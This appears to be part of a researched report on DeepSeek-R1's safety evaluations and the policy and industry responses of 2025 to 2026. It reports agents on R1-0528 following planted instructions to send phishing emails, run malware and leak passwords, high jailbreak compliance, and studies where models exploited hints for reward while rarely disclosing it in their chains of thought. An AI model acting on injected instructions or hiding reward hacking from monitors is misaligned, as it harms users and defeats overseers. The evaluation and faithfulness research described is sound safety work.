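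Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, found that 12 per cent of answers from a distilled version of R1 were unsafe, compared with 1.2 per cent from a test version of OpenAI's o3-mini. The distilled version has 70 billion parameters and is built on Llama, so the result is weak evidence about R1 itself.

Comparing R1 with the V3 chat model is more informative, because DeepSeek built both on V3-Base. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) sent both models 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and had another model judge the answers. R1 gave harmful answers to 30 per cent and V3 to 18 per cent. The difference was largest for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave harmful answers to 13 of 28 requests (46.4 per cent) and V3 to 1 (3.6 per cent). Those 28 requests account for half of the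 overall gap between the models.

DeepSeek's own results support the same conclusion. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes a safety report with data from April 2025, so DeepSeek completed the report at least two months after releasing the model. The company wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as discrimination, crime and self-harm, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. R1 on its own gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of the questions, and V3 to 17.6 per cent.

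In DeepSeek's own app, the rate for R1 fell to 8.5 per cent because the company adds a filter. The filter checks each user's message against a list of keywords and, if it finds a match, sends the exchange to V3, which decides whether the service should withdraw the answer. People who download R1 do not get this filter, though DeepSeek published the instructions it gives V3 and recommended that other operators build something similar.

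| Test | Harmful or unsafe answers from R1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco and University of Pennsylvania, 50 jailbreaks (Dyos; Futurism) | 100% | o1-preview 26%, Llama 3.1 96% |
| HarmBench, 200 requests (Marjanović and colleagues) | 30% | V3 18%, a small Llama 3.1 13.5%, Google's small Gemma 2 0.5% |
| DeepSeek's 1,120 questions, model alone (*DeepSeek-R1*) | 25.2% | V3 17.6% |
| The same questions, with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | V3 5.3%, o1 9.0%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10.7%, GPT-4o 22.0% |

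The rates differ so much mainly because the tests used different requests. Cisco's researchers used prompts designed to defeat safeguards, while many of DeepSeek's questions were ordinary questions about sensitive subjects. The tests also used different judges. DeepSeek's figures for the American models in the last row include the effect of any filters their makers use, so the fair comparison is with R1 behind its filter. On that basis R1 did about as well as o1, although o1 declined half of the questions and R1 only 27 per cent.

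### The CAISI evaluation

The American safety institute tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and published the results on 30 September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared R1, its May update (R1-0528) and DeepSeek's newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them itself, so it tested them without the filter in DeepSeek's app.

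When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in the material used by agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as handling email by themselves. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

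Besides testing safety, CAISI reported that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini matched that DeepSeek model at 35 per cent lower cost on average, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) highlighted the official description of Chinese models as "adversary AI".

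The security results are still useful to anyone choosing a model for an automated system, because they cover agent hijacking, which the early tests of R1 did not. But the comparison does not show what caused R1's weakness. Three of the four American models were closed, and their makers could add filters that CAISI could not remove. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight like R1, but NIST's summary gives no separate figure for it.

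### Three sources of risk

Some risks existed because DeepSeek is a Chinese company. Its privacy policy says it stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). This risk applies to people who use DeepSeek's app, since those who run R1 on their own computers don't send DeepSeek any data.

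Censorship, by contrast, is partly built into the model's parameters. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. NIST reports that in a later test with more questions, R1-0528 agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about the same share in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English.

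Open-weight models from any country lack reliable safeguards, because users can remove a filter or retrain the model to stop refusing. In July 2026, CAISI found signs that GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people can get around the safeguards of any open-weight model they host themselves (NIST, 2026). Better safety training by DeepSeek would have stopped careless users of R1 but not determined ones.

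Reasoning models also bring risks of their own. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 could rewrite harmful requests so that other companies' models were much more likely to answer them. A chain of thought can also contain harmful material that the final answer leaves out. When DeepSeek tested R1 on HarmBench without its filter, 58 per cent of the responses were rated safe when the judge saw only the final answer, but 35 per cent when it also saw the reasoning. DeepSeek says R1 did badly on HarmBench largely because it reproduced copyrighted song lyrics, so many of these failures were not dangerous.

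It is less clear that reasoning training itself makes a model less safe. R1 was less safe than V3 in two tests, but DeepSeek used its safety reward only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. DeepSeek's figures for o1 show that a reasoning model can refuse often.

### Bans on DeepSeek

Governments acted mostly because of the risk to data. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on 31 January 2025, along with the Chinese social media apps RedNote and Lemon8, according to StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025). OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025) says Governor Greg Abbott was worried about data collection and Chinese infiltration of critical infrastructure. RedNote and Lemon8 are not reasoning models, so Texas was probably not responding to what R1 could do.

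Taiwan and Australia banned the DeepSeek app from government devices, and Italy blocked it nationwide over privacy concerns (GZERO Media, *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*). In July, the Czech government banned it in public administration. Two members of the US Congress proposed banning it from federal devices after a report that its code could send data to a Chinese state-backed telecommunications company (Confino, 2025, *A new bill would ban DeepSeek from government devices*). They later warned state governors that users were giving the Chinese Communist Party "contracts, documents, and financial records" (Freifeld, 2025, *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*).

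Channel8's *List of Countries and U.S. Entities That Have Banned DeepSeek* reports that, as an exception, some Pentagon staff could still use DeepSeek's model through Ask Sage, an approved platform with no direct connection to Chinese servers. If that is right, officials were worried about where the data went, and the Pentagon at first accepted a model with weak safeguards as long as the data stayed in the United States.

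Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, its parent, the hedge fund High Flyer, or anywhere in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The ban also covers contractors, though the defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as scientific research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Another section bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems. Because the Pentagon ban covers the AI itself, running R1 on American servers is no longer a way to avoid the restrictions.

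The same act also contains safety measures unrelated to DeepSeek. It requires the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys, which will become binding on suppliers, according to Lawfare. It also creates a committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating advanced AI and limiting its risks, and requires a standard method for assessing the models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI. These new duties fall on the military and its suppliers, and do not require a company to test a model before releasing it to the public.

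### What researchers learned from R1

Safety researchers could also read R1's reasoning, run the model as often as they liked and change its parameters, which OpenAI had not allowed with o1. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) describes how researchers used this access to retrain R1's distilled models to refuse harmful requests. The paper gives examples of requests that the original answered in full and the retrained version declined.

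The most important research concerned faithfulness, or how well a chain of thought reflects what led a model to its answer. If a model wrote down a harmful plan, a person or a program could read it and intervene. That works only if the written reasoning includes the considerations that influenced the model.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models acknowledge misleading cues that influence their answers. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If the model switched to the professor's answer, the line had probably influenced it. A second model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged that influence. Repeating the professor's opinion did not count as acknowledgement.

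R1 acknowledged the professor's influence in 59 per cent of such cases and V3 in only 7 per cent. R1 acknowledged other cues less often, at 34 per cent for a long argument for a wrong answer and 25 per cent for a black square printed next to the suggested answer. When the user asked "Are you sure?", all the models almost never acknowledged that the question had changed their answer.

Chua and Evans suggest that the difference between R1 and V3 comes from training. DeepSeek rewarded R1 mainly for correct final answers, which put little pressure on it to make its reasoning look good. Developers of ordinary chatbots often score the whole response with a reward model that predicts what people like, and people may prefer a neat explanation to an honest but confused one. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model and had it score pairs of responses, it scored the unfaithful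 ones higher. This evidence is indirect because they could not examine the reward models that companies use.

#### Anthropic's experiment with hints

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar method in 2025 and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer that the model had supposedly obtained improperly. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer chain of thought is not a sign that the model is being honest.

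The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Someone monitoring the chain of thought for that kind of cheating would have missed nearly all of it.

The exact percentages vary between studies. Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and found that R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8 per cent of the time, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Part of the difference comes from how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same responses in three ways, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, about a third of the gap between the two figures for R1.

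Using a simple keyword search, Young also found that about 87.5 per cent of the models' chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers did. A user who sees only the answer would therefore miss most of these influences. This supports publishing chains of thought, as DeepSeek did, even though they are an incomplete record.

These studies cost DeepSeek nothing, did not depend on any government programme and do not appear in anyone's safety budget. R1's release allowed universities that could never have trained a comparable model to do this research.

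### The Paris summit

France and India hosted the third international AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park on 10 and 11 February 2025, two weeks after the market fall. Safety had become a lower priority at the summits well before R1 was released. France had agreed in 2023 to host one, and by 2024 its government was calling it the AI Action Summit and planning sessions on jobs, culture and public services as well as risk.

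Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The future of AI, he said, would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned other countries against cheap technology subsidised by authoritarian governments, but his examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and he did not name DeepSeek. Reuters had reported that the American delegation would not include staff from the US safety institute.

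About 60 countries, including China, signed a general declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government's objection differed from Vance's. It complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The declaration created no budgets or testing duties, so the two refusals did little practical harm to safety work.

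President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private AI investment in France. He compared it to Stargate, not to anything DeepSeek had done. The announcement was a racing response by the measures used here, but R1 was at most a secondary influence.

### New names for the safety institutes

Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study the criminal use of AI.

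The institute kept its budget of about £66 million a year and continued to test advanced models, although its new name sounded like a retreat from safety. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund, with outside partners, for research on aligning AI systems with human intentions. Kyle did not present the change as a response to R1. Ministers had been stressing economic growth since at least 13 January, when they published a plan to expand AI in Britain.

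The American institute was in a weaker position. Congress had allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, roughly an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Trump had also revoked the executive order that gave it much of its work. Its director left in early February 2025, and later that month news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees. Many of the institute's staff were recent hires because the institute was new, but it is unclear how many it lost.

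On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He kept the institute's voluntary testing agreements with American companies and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. NIST also lists several new tasks, including assessing "adversary AI systems", the use of foreign AI and the state of international competition.

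R1 very probably influenced those new tasks. Before January 2025, American officials had little reason to examine a Chinese chatbot as something Americans might use. By that September, downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent. CAISI's work on Chinese models produced the best public figures on R1's security, but comparing prices and political bias takes a small institute's time away from testing the more capable American models.

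### The AI Action Plan

Trump's order of 23 January 2025, signed before the markets fell, gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI plan. They published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. It opens by describing a race for "global dominance", and most of its roughly 90 recommendations are about removing regulations, building data centres and exporting American technology.

It is less hostile to safety than Vance's speech. The plan calls for:

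- research on understanding how AI models work and on keeping them under control;
- CAISI tests of leading American models for cyber, chemical, biological and other national security risks;
- screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a dangerous virus;
- published CAISI evaluations of Chinese models, including their agreement with Communist Party talking points.

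According to NIST, the September evaluation of DeepSeek resulted directly from the last item. The plan also encourages American companies to release open-weight models, on the grounds that the models that become standard worldwide will give their country influence. R1 had just shown how quickly a free Chinese model could spread, which probably also strengthened that argument.

The White House plan provided no money, since such a plan cannot appropriate funds, and it did not legally require companies to submit their models for testing. Whether officials could work on safety had been in doubt since February. The plan gave them permission, but they still had to find the staff and budget.

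### The attempt to bar state AI laws

With no federal safety law, the states were the main potential source of testing requirements. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had already proposed a pause on new AI rules in May 2024, before R1 was released.

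Even Amodei accepted part of the argument about China. In the ChinaTalk interview, he called the claim that China would "jump ahead and beat us" if safety laws slowed American companies "absolutely correct". He proposed using export controls to build a lead of about two years, so that American companies could spend perhaps six months of it making their systems safe. He still opposed the ten-year ban on state laws that June, because Congress was offering no federal rules to replace them.

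On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Republican governors and state attorneys general had objected to losing their powers, and many senators wanted states to be able to protect children and artists. Framing AI as a race failed to save the ban less than six months after R1's release, and the ban's opponents were mostly concerned with issues other than catastrophic risk.

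Republican leaders tried again in the autumn through the defence authorisation act, but failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and telling federal agencies to consider withholding some funds from states with burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so existing state laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down.

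### California's SB 53

The strongest new American AI safety requirements of 2025 came from California. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced a new bill, SB 53, in early January 2025, about two weeks before R1 came out. He expanded it that summer to reflect the experts' report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

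SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. They must publish a report with each new model they release, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

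SB 53 requires companies to explain their safety tests but does not specify any, so it is weaker than SB 1047, which would have required safety tests before release. It still clearly increases companies' duties, and California enacted it while the federal government was trying to stop states from passing such laws.

The threshold is odd in light of R1, because training V3 and R1 together took only about one-thirtieth of that much computing, so the law would not have covered R1. Legislators had eight months to consider that a model near the frontier could fall far below the threshold, but they kept it, so R1 did not lead California to regulate cheap open-weight models. There is a reasonable case for their choice, since a lower threshold would cover many small developers and the most dangerous models are likely to be the largest.

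| Decision | Planned before R1? | Link officials made to R1 | Effect on safety resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Yes, including its broader agenda | None in Vance's speech | No new budgets or duties |
| Renaming of the UK institute, February | The turn to growth was | None prominent | Budget kept, new team on crime, narrower subject |
| Bans on DeepSeek, from January | No | Direct, mostly about data | No new testing of models for harm |
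| Renaming of the US institute, June | Trump had already revoked the order behind much of its work | Indirect, through its tasks on foreign AI | Staff uncertain, some testing redirected to Chinese models |
| AI Action Plan, July | Ordered a few days after R1, before the market fall | Indirect, through tests of Chinese models | New tasks without new money |
| Attempts to bar state AI laws, May to December | The idea dates from 2024 | Mostly to China in general | Would have cut duties, but Congress refused |
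| SB 53, September | Yes | None prominent | New duties to publish and report |

R1 may also have contributed to government inaction. In July 2024 the British government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. The change in US policy is therefore the more likely cause, though R1 had made it easier for ministers to argue that strict rules would drive AI companies elsewhere.

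## How AI companies and safety funders responded

On the evening of 27 January 2025, hours after Nvidia's shares fell, Sam Altman praised R1 on X and promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models. He added, "we will pull up some releases" (The Hill, *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*). Faster releases are one sign of a racing response, and Altman named R1 as the reason for them.

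### Releases and openness

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later, as scheduled. It had announced in December 2024 that the model would come out at the end of January, and Altman had repeated the date three days before R1 came out.

Deep Research, an agent that browses the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations, followed on 2 February. OpenAI had given no public date for it, so the company may have brought the launch forward. Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that OpenAI published Deep Research's system card, which describes a model's safety tests, weeks after the launch. A hurried launch could explain the delay, but so could the staged release. OpenAI at first offered Deep Research only to customers paying $200 a month, and it published the card when it extended access to cheaper plans.

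OpenAI's later releases don't show a steady acceleration. In February Altman said the company would build its larger reasoning model, o3, into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. In April he changed his mind and the company released o3, while GPT-5 did not come out until August.

R1's influence on how much reasoning OpenAI displayed is better documented. In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 January, Altman promised users a more detailed view of the models' reasoning and credited R1 with changing the company's mind. A week later OpenAI began showing longer summaries of o3-mini's chain of thought. It still hid the original text, so researchers could not use these summaries to study faithfulness as they did with R1. Anthropic displayed the chain of thought of Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it released that model in late February.

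In the same session, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a new strategy. The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* lists this among the ways American executives prepared to compete, along with reports that Meta had set up "war rooms" to respond to DeepSeek. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Altman presented them as an American alternative based on democratic values, framing the release as part of a contest with China.

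OpenAI postponed the open-weight release in July to run more safety tests, because it could not take the models back afterwards. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. They concluded that it still fell short of the level at which the company requires special safeguards. R1 probably contributed to this testing by pushing OpenAI towards open weights, but releasing the weights also created the risk that OpenAI was testing for.

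### Capital spending

Investors sold Nvidia's shares in January partly because cheaper training seemed to mean AI companies would need fewer chips. The four largest American buyers then spent more than they had planned. The figures in the table are in billions of dollars and come from the companies' own accounts and announcements.

| Company | 2024 | First plan for 2025 | Date of plan | Actual 2025 |
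|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (financial year to June) | 56 | 80 | 3 January | 88 |
| Meta | 39 | 60–65 | 24 January | 72 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 75 | 4 February | 91 |
| Amazon | 83 | about 100 | 6 February | 131 |
| **Total** | **about 230** | **up to 320** | | **about 380** |

The first two totals match IFP's figures for AI infrastructure, but most of the amounts cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, so AI spending was lower. The totals also understate the growth because they use Microsoft's financial year. Counting its spending by calendar year raises the 2025 total to about $410 billion.

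Spending grew by about 65 per cent from 2024 to 2025, well above the planned 39 per cent. Executives explained why cheaper AI had not changed their minds. Microsoft's Satya Nadella invoked the Jevons paradox on X as the sell-off began. Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors in February that when computing becomes cheaper, customers find more uses for it and spend more overall. Mark Zuckerberg said it was too early to know what R1 meant for spending, but he expected Meta to need a great deal of computing for inference even if training became cheaper. Altman also resisted the idea that future advances would cost less, according to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*.

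All four men had already committed huge sums to data centres and had reason to reassure their investors. Their later spending shows that they meant what they said, but not that R1 made them spend more. Microsoft and Meta had published their plans before the market fell, and Alphabet and Amazon published theirs within two weeks afterward, too soon for R1 to have had much effect on budgets that large. When the companies raised their plans later in the year, they mostly cited orders from cloud customers that exceeded the available capacity.

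### OpenAI's testing time

On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, while testers of o3 had days. Some had less than a week, and one described the practice as reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

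The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays two more specific complaints from the same report. The first was that OpenAI had promised to test how dangerous its models could become after fine-tuning, which is extra training on specialised material such as biology, but had run these tests only on older, less capable models. The second was that testers sometimes examined a "checkpoint", an unfinished version of a model that the company went on changing before release.

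OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no agreed standard required fine-tuning tests.

Automation is a reasonable answer for dangers that testers already know how to measure, because a computer can put thousands of questions about known weapons to a new model overnight. Automation is less useful for dangers that nobody has yet written a test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, wrote in April that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

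The comparison between six months and a few days probably exaggerates the change. GPT-4 was a new kind of product for OpenAI, whereas o3 succeeded a reasoning model that the company had already tested. The six months may also describe the whole testing effort, and the few days only the access that particular testers received. Still, eight sources are good evidence that testing time fell, and OpenAI published no figures that contradict them.

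The Decoder and City AM both name American companies, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, as the competitors OpenAI was trying to keep up with. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper report, OpenAI attributed its faster pace to advances in reasoning, which let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It was therefore building automated tests that could keep up. OpenAI had been developing reasoning models since before R1, so it would have faced this pressure on testing time even without a Chinese competitor, though R1 may have added to it by increasing competition in reasoning models.

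### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks by a wide margin. It published no model card, which is Google's term for what OpenAI calls a system card. Google had voluntarily committed three times to report on its models' abilities and risks, at the White House in July 2023, in a G7 code of conduct that October, and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The White House commitments covered major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art, and Nolan and Kahn thought Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified.

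Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model. In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available, and it published a longer report in June. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager".

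Google said that the public version in March was only a preview and that it had tested the model before releasing it. It called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". For months it did not say whether government testers had examined the model. It confirmed in August that the UK AI Security Institute had done so, after 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing it of a breach of trust. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name outside testers and say how long each had for testing, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025).

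That request about deployment addresses the main weakness in Google's defence. People could misuse a preview just as they could a finished product, so a company that delays the start of its reporting duty can leave outsiders uninformed during the riskiest weeks. But late reporting doesn't prove that Google did less testing. If its August statement is accurate, the testing took place and the public learned about it late.

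Other companies also published less about safety that spring. Meta released few safety details about Llama 4, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Nolan and Kahn mention growing rivalry between large technology companies and the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation as possible reasons. In Transformer's account of the Gemini launch, the competitor was OpenAI, whose new image generator took most of the public's attention that week. None of these accounts attributes Google's delay to DeepSeek or any other Chinese company.

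### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without special safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, for instance by helping a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create new ones. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

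The version of 15 April 2025 added a clause on what happens if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it must first confirm rigorously that such a release has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
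- it announces the change publicly;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is about marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds to what already exists. If anyone can download a model that helps with biological weapons, a refusal by ChatGPT will stop few determined attackers. The argument against it is that every company could use the same reasoning to weaken its safeguards. The third condition is meant to prevent this race to the bottom, but it requires little if the other company has almost no safeguards. The first condition is then nearly the only real limit, and OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the company has met it.

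Goldman and Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had also stopped treating mass persuasion as one of the framework's tracked risks. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules on how people may use its products.

OpenAI names no rival or country in the clause. R1 had weak safeguards but would not have triggered the clause. It was no more capable than OpenAI's most advanced models, which OpenAI said in the same document were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks, even without safeguards. A future open-weight model is the most obvious candidate to trigger the clause, because users can easily remove its safeguards. By 2025 the strongest open-weight models were increasingly Chinese, but Meta and OpenAI also released open-weight models, so an American company could trigger the clause too.

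The framework still led to stronger safeguards that year. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and added protections before releasing it, though it said it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level. A year later the company paused part of its training for two weeks. It attributed the pause to the growing risk of developing and testing its own models, not to a rival's actions.

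### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable, and to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time.

Anthropic justified the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, it argued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

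One company executive gave a similar reason to *Time*, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic also said that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that federal discussions of safety had made little progress, according to Firstpost.

The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces an exception for competitors back to the first version. The exception originally covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened it, so that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic made this change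 three months before R1's release, and OpenAI's clause of April 2025 closely resembles it.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause in practice, and that a company facing a costly pause has a reason not to admit that its model has reached a dangerous level. The new policy keeps all existing safeguards. It requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals it will grade itself against. But they noted that Anthropic still mostly judges its own work, and feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without offering anything in return.

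Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. It will hold back a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. The July 2026 version of its policy still contains the appendix on competitors.

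Amodei and Aschenbrenner had argued that a leading country should use some of its lead for safety, and the first promise makes this a rule for one company. A close competitor from any country would release Anthropic from this promise, and R1 had shown how short a lead can be. The second promise is just as fragile, because it is suspended if any relevant competitor, Chinese or American, is careless.

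Anthropic named no competitor or country in its published reasons. Its closest rivals in February 2026 were OpenAI and Google, so the executive's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" most naturally refers to American companies. R1 could have had an indirect influence, because American politicians used it to argue for the emphasis on competitiveness that Anthropic later complained about. But that link is weak, because the two events were thirteen months apart and policy in Washington had begun to change before R1.

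### Lobbying

Companies mentioned China far more often in what they told the government. OpenAI's March 2025 proposals to the White House for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count. OpenAI used competition with China to support each of its requests, including faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and freedom to train models on copyrighted material. It had wanted most of these things before R1, but now cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

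Anthropic used R1 differently in its submission that month. It pointed out that the model had answered most questions about biological weapons even when the user's harmful purpose was obvious, and concluded that the government needed to be able to test both foreign and American models quickly. This is a rare case of a company using R1 to ask for more safety resources. Anthropic also asked for tighter chip controls, so it too linked R1 to a policy it already supported.

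Companies and investors then put money into elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are American political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta started two super PACs, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere. It also funds the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China.

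In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Leading the Future, on the opposing side, had raised five times as much.

### Money for safety research

No organisation publishes a consistently defined yearly total of AI safety spending by philanthropists, governments and companies. Some funders include work on AI policy or on defences against biological weapons, while others count only technical research. Many grants also run for several years, so the amount announced in 2025 is not the amount that researchers spent that year. Without such a total, funding announcements are the best available evidence on whether R1 changed safety funding.

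| Commitment | Amount | Announced | Link to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI, from the British research agency ARIA | £59 million over several years | 2024 | None, predates it |
| Schmidt Sciences grants for AI safety science | $10 million | February 2025 | None stated, probably planned earlier |
| Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research | About $40 million over five months | February 2025 | None stated, probably planned earlier |
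| Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute | £15 million, later £27 million | July 2025 and February 2026 | None stated |
| OpenAI Foundation | Part of $25 billion, with no annual amount | October 2025 | None stated |

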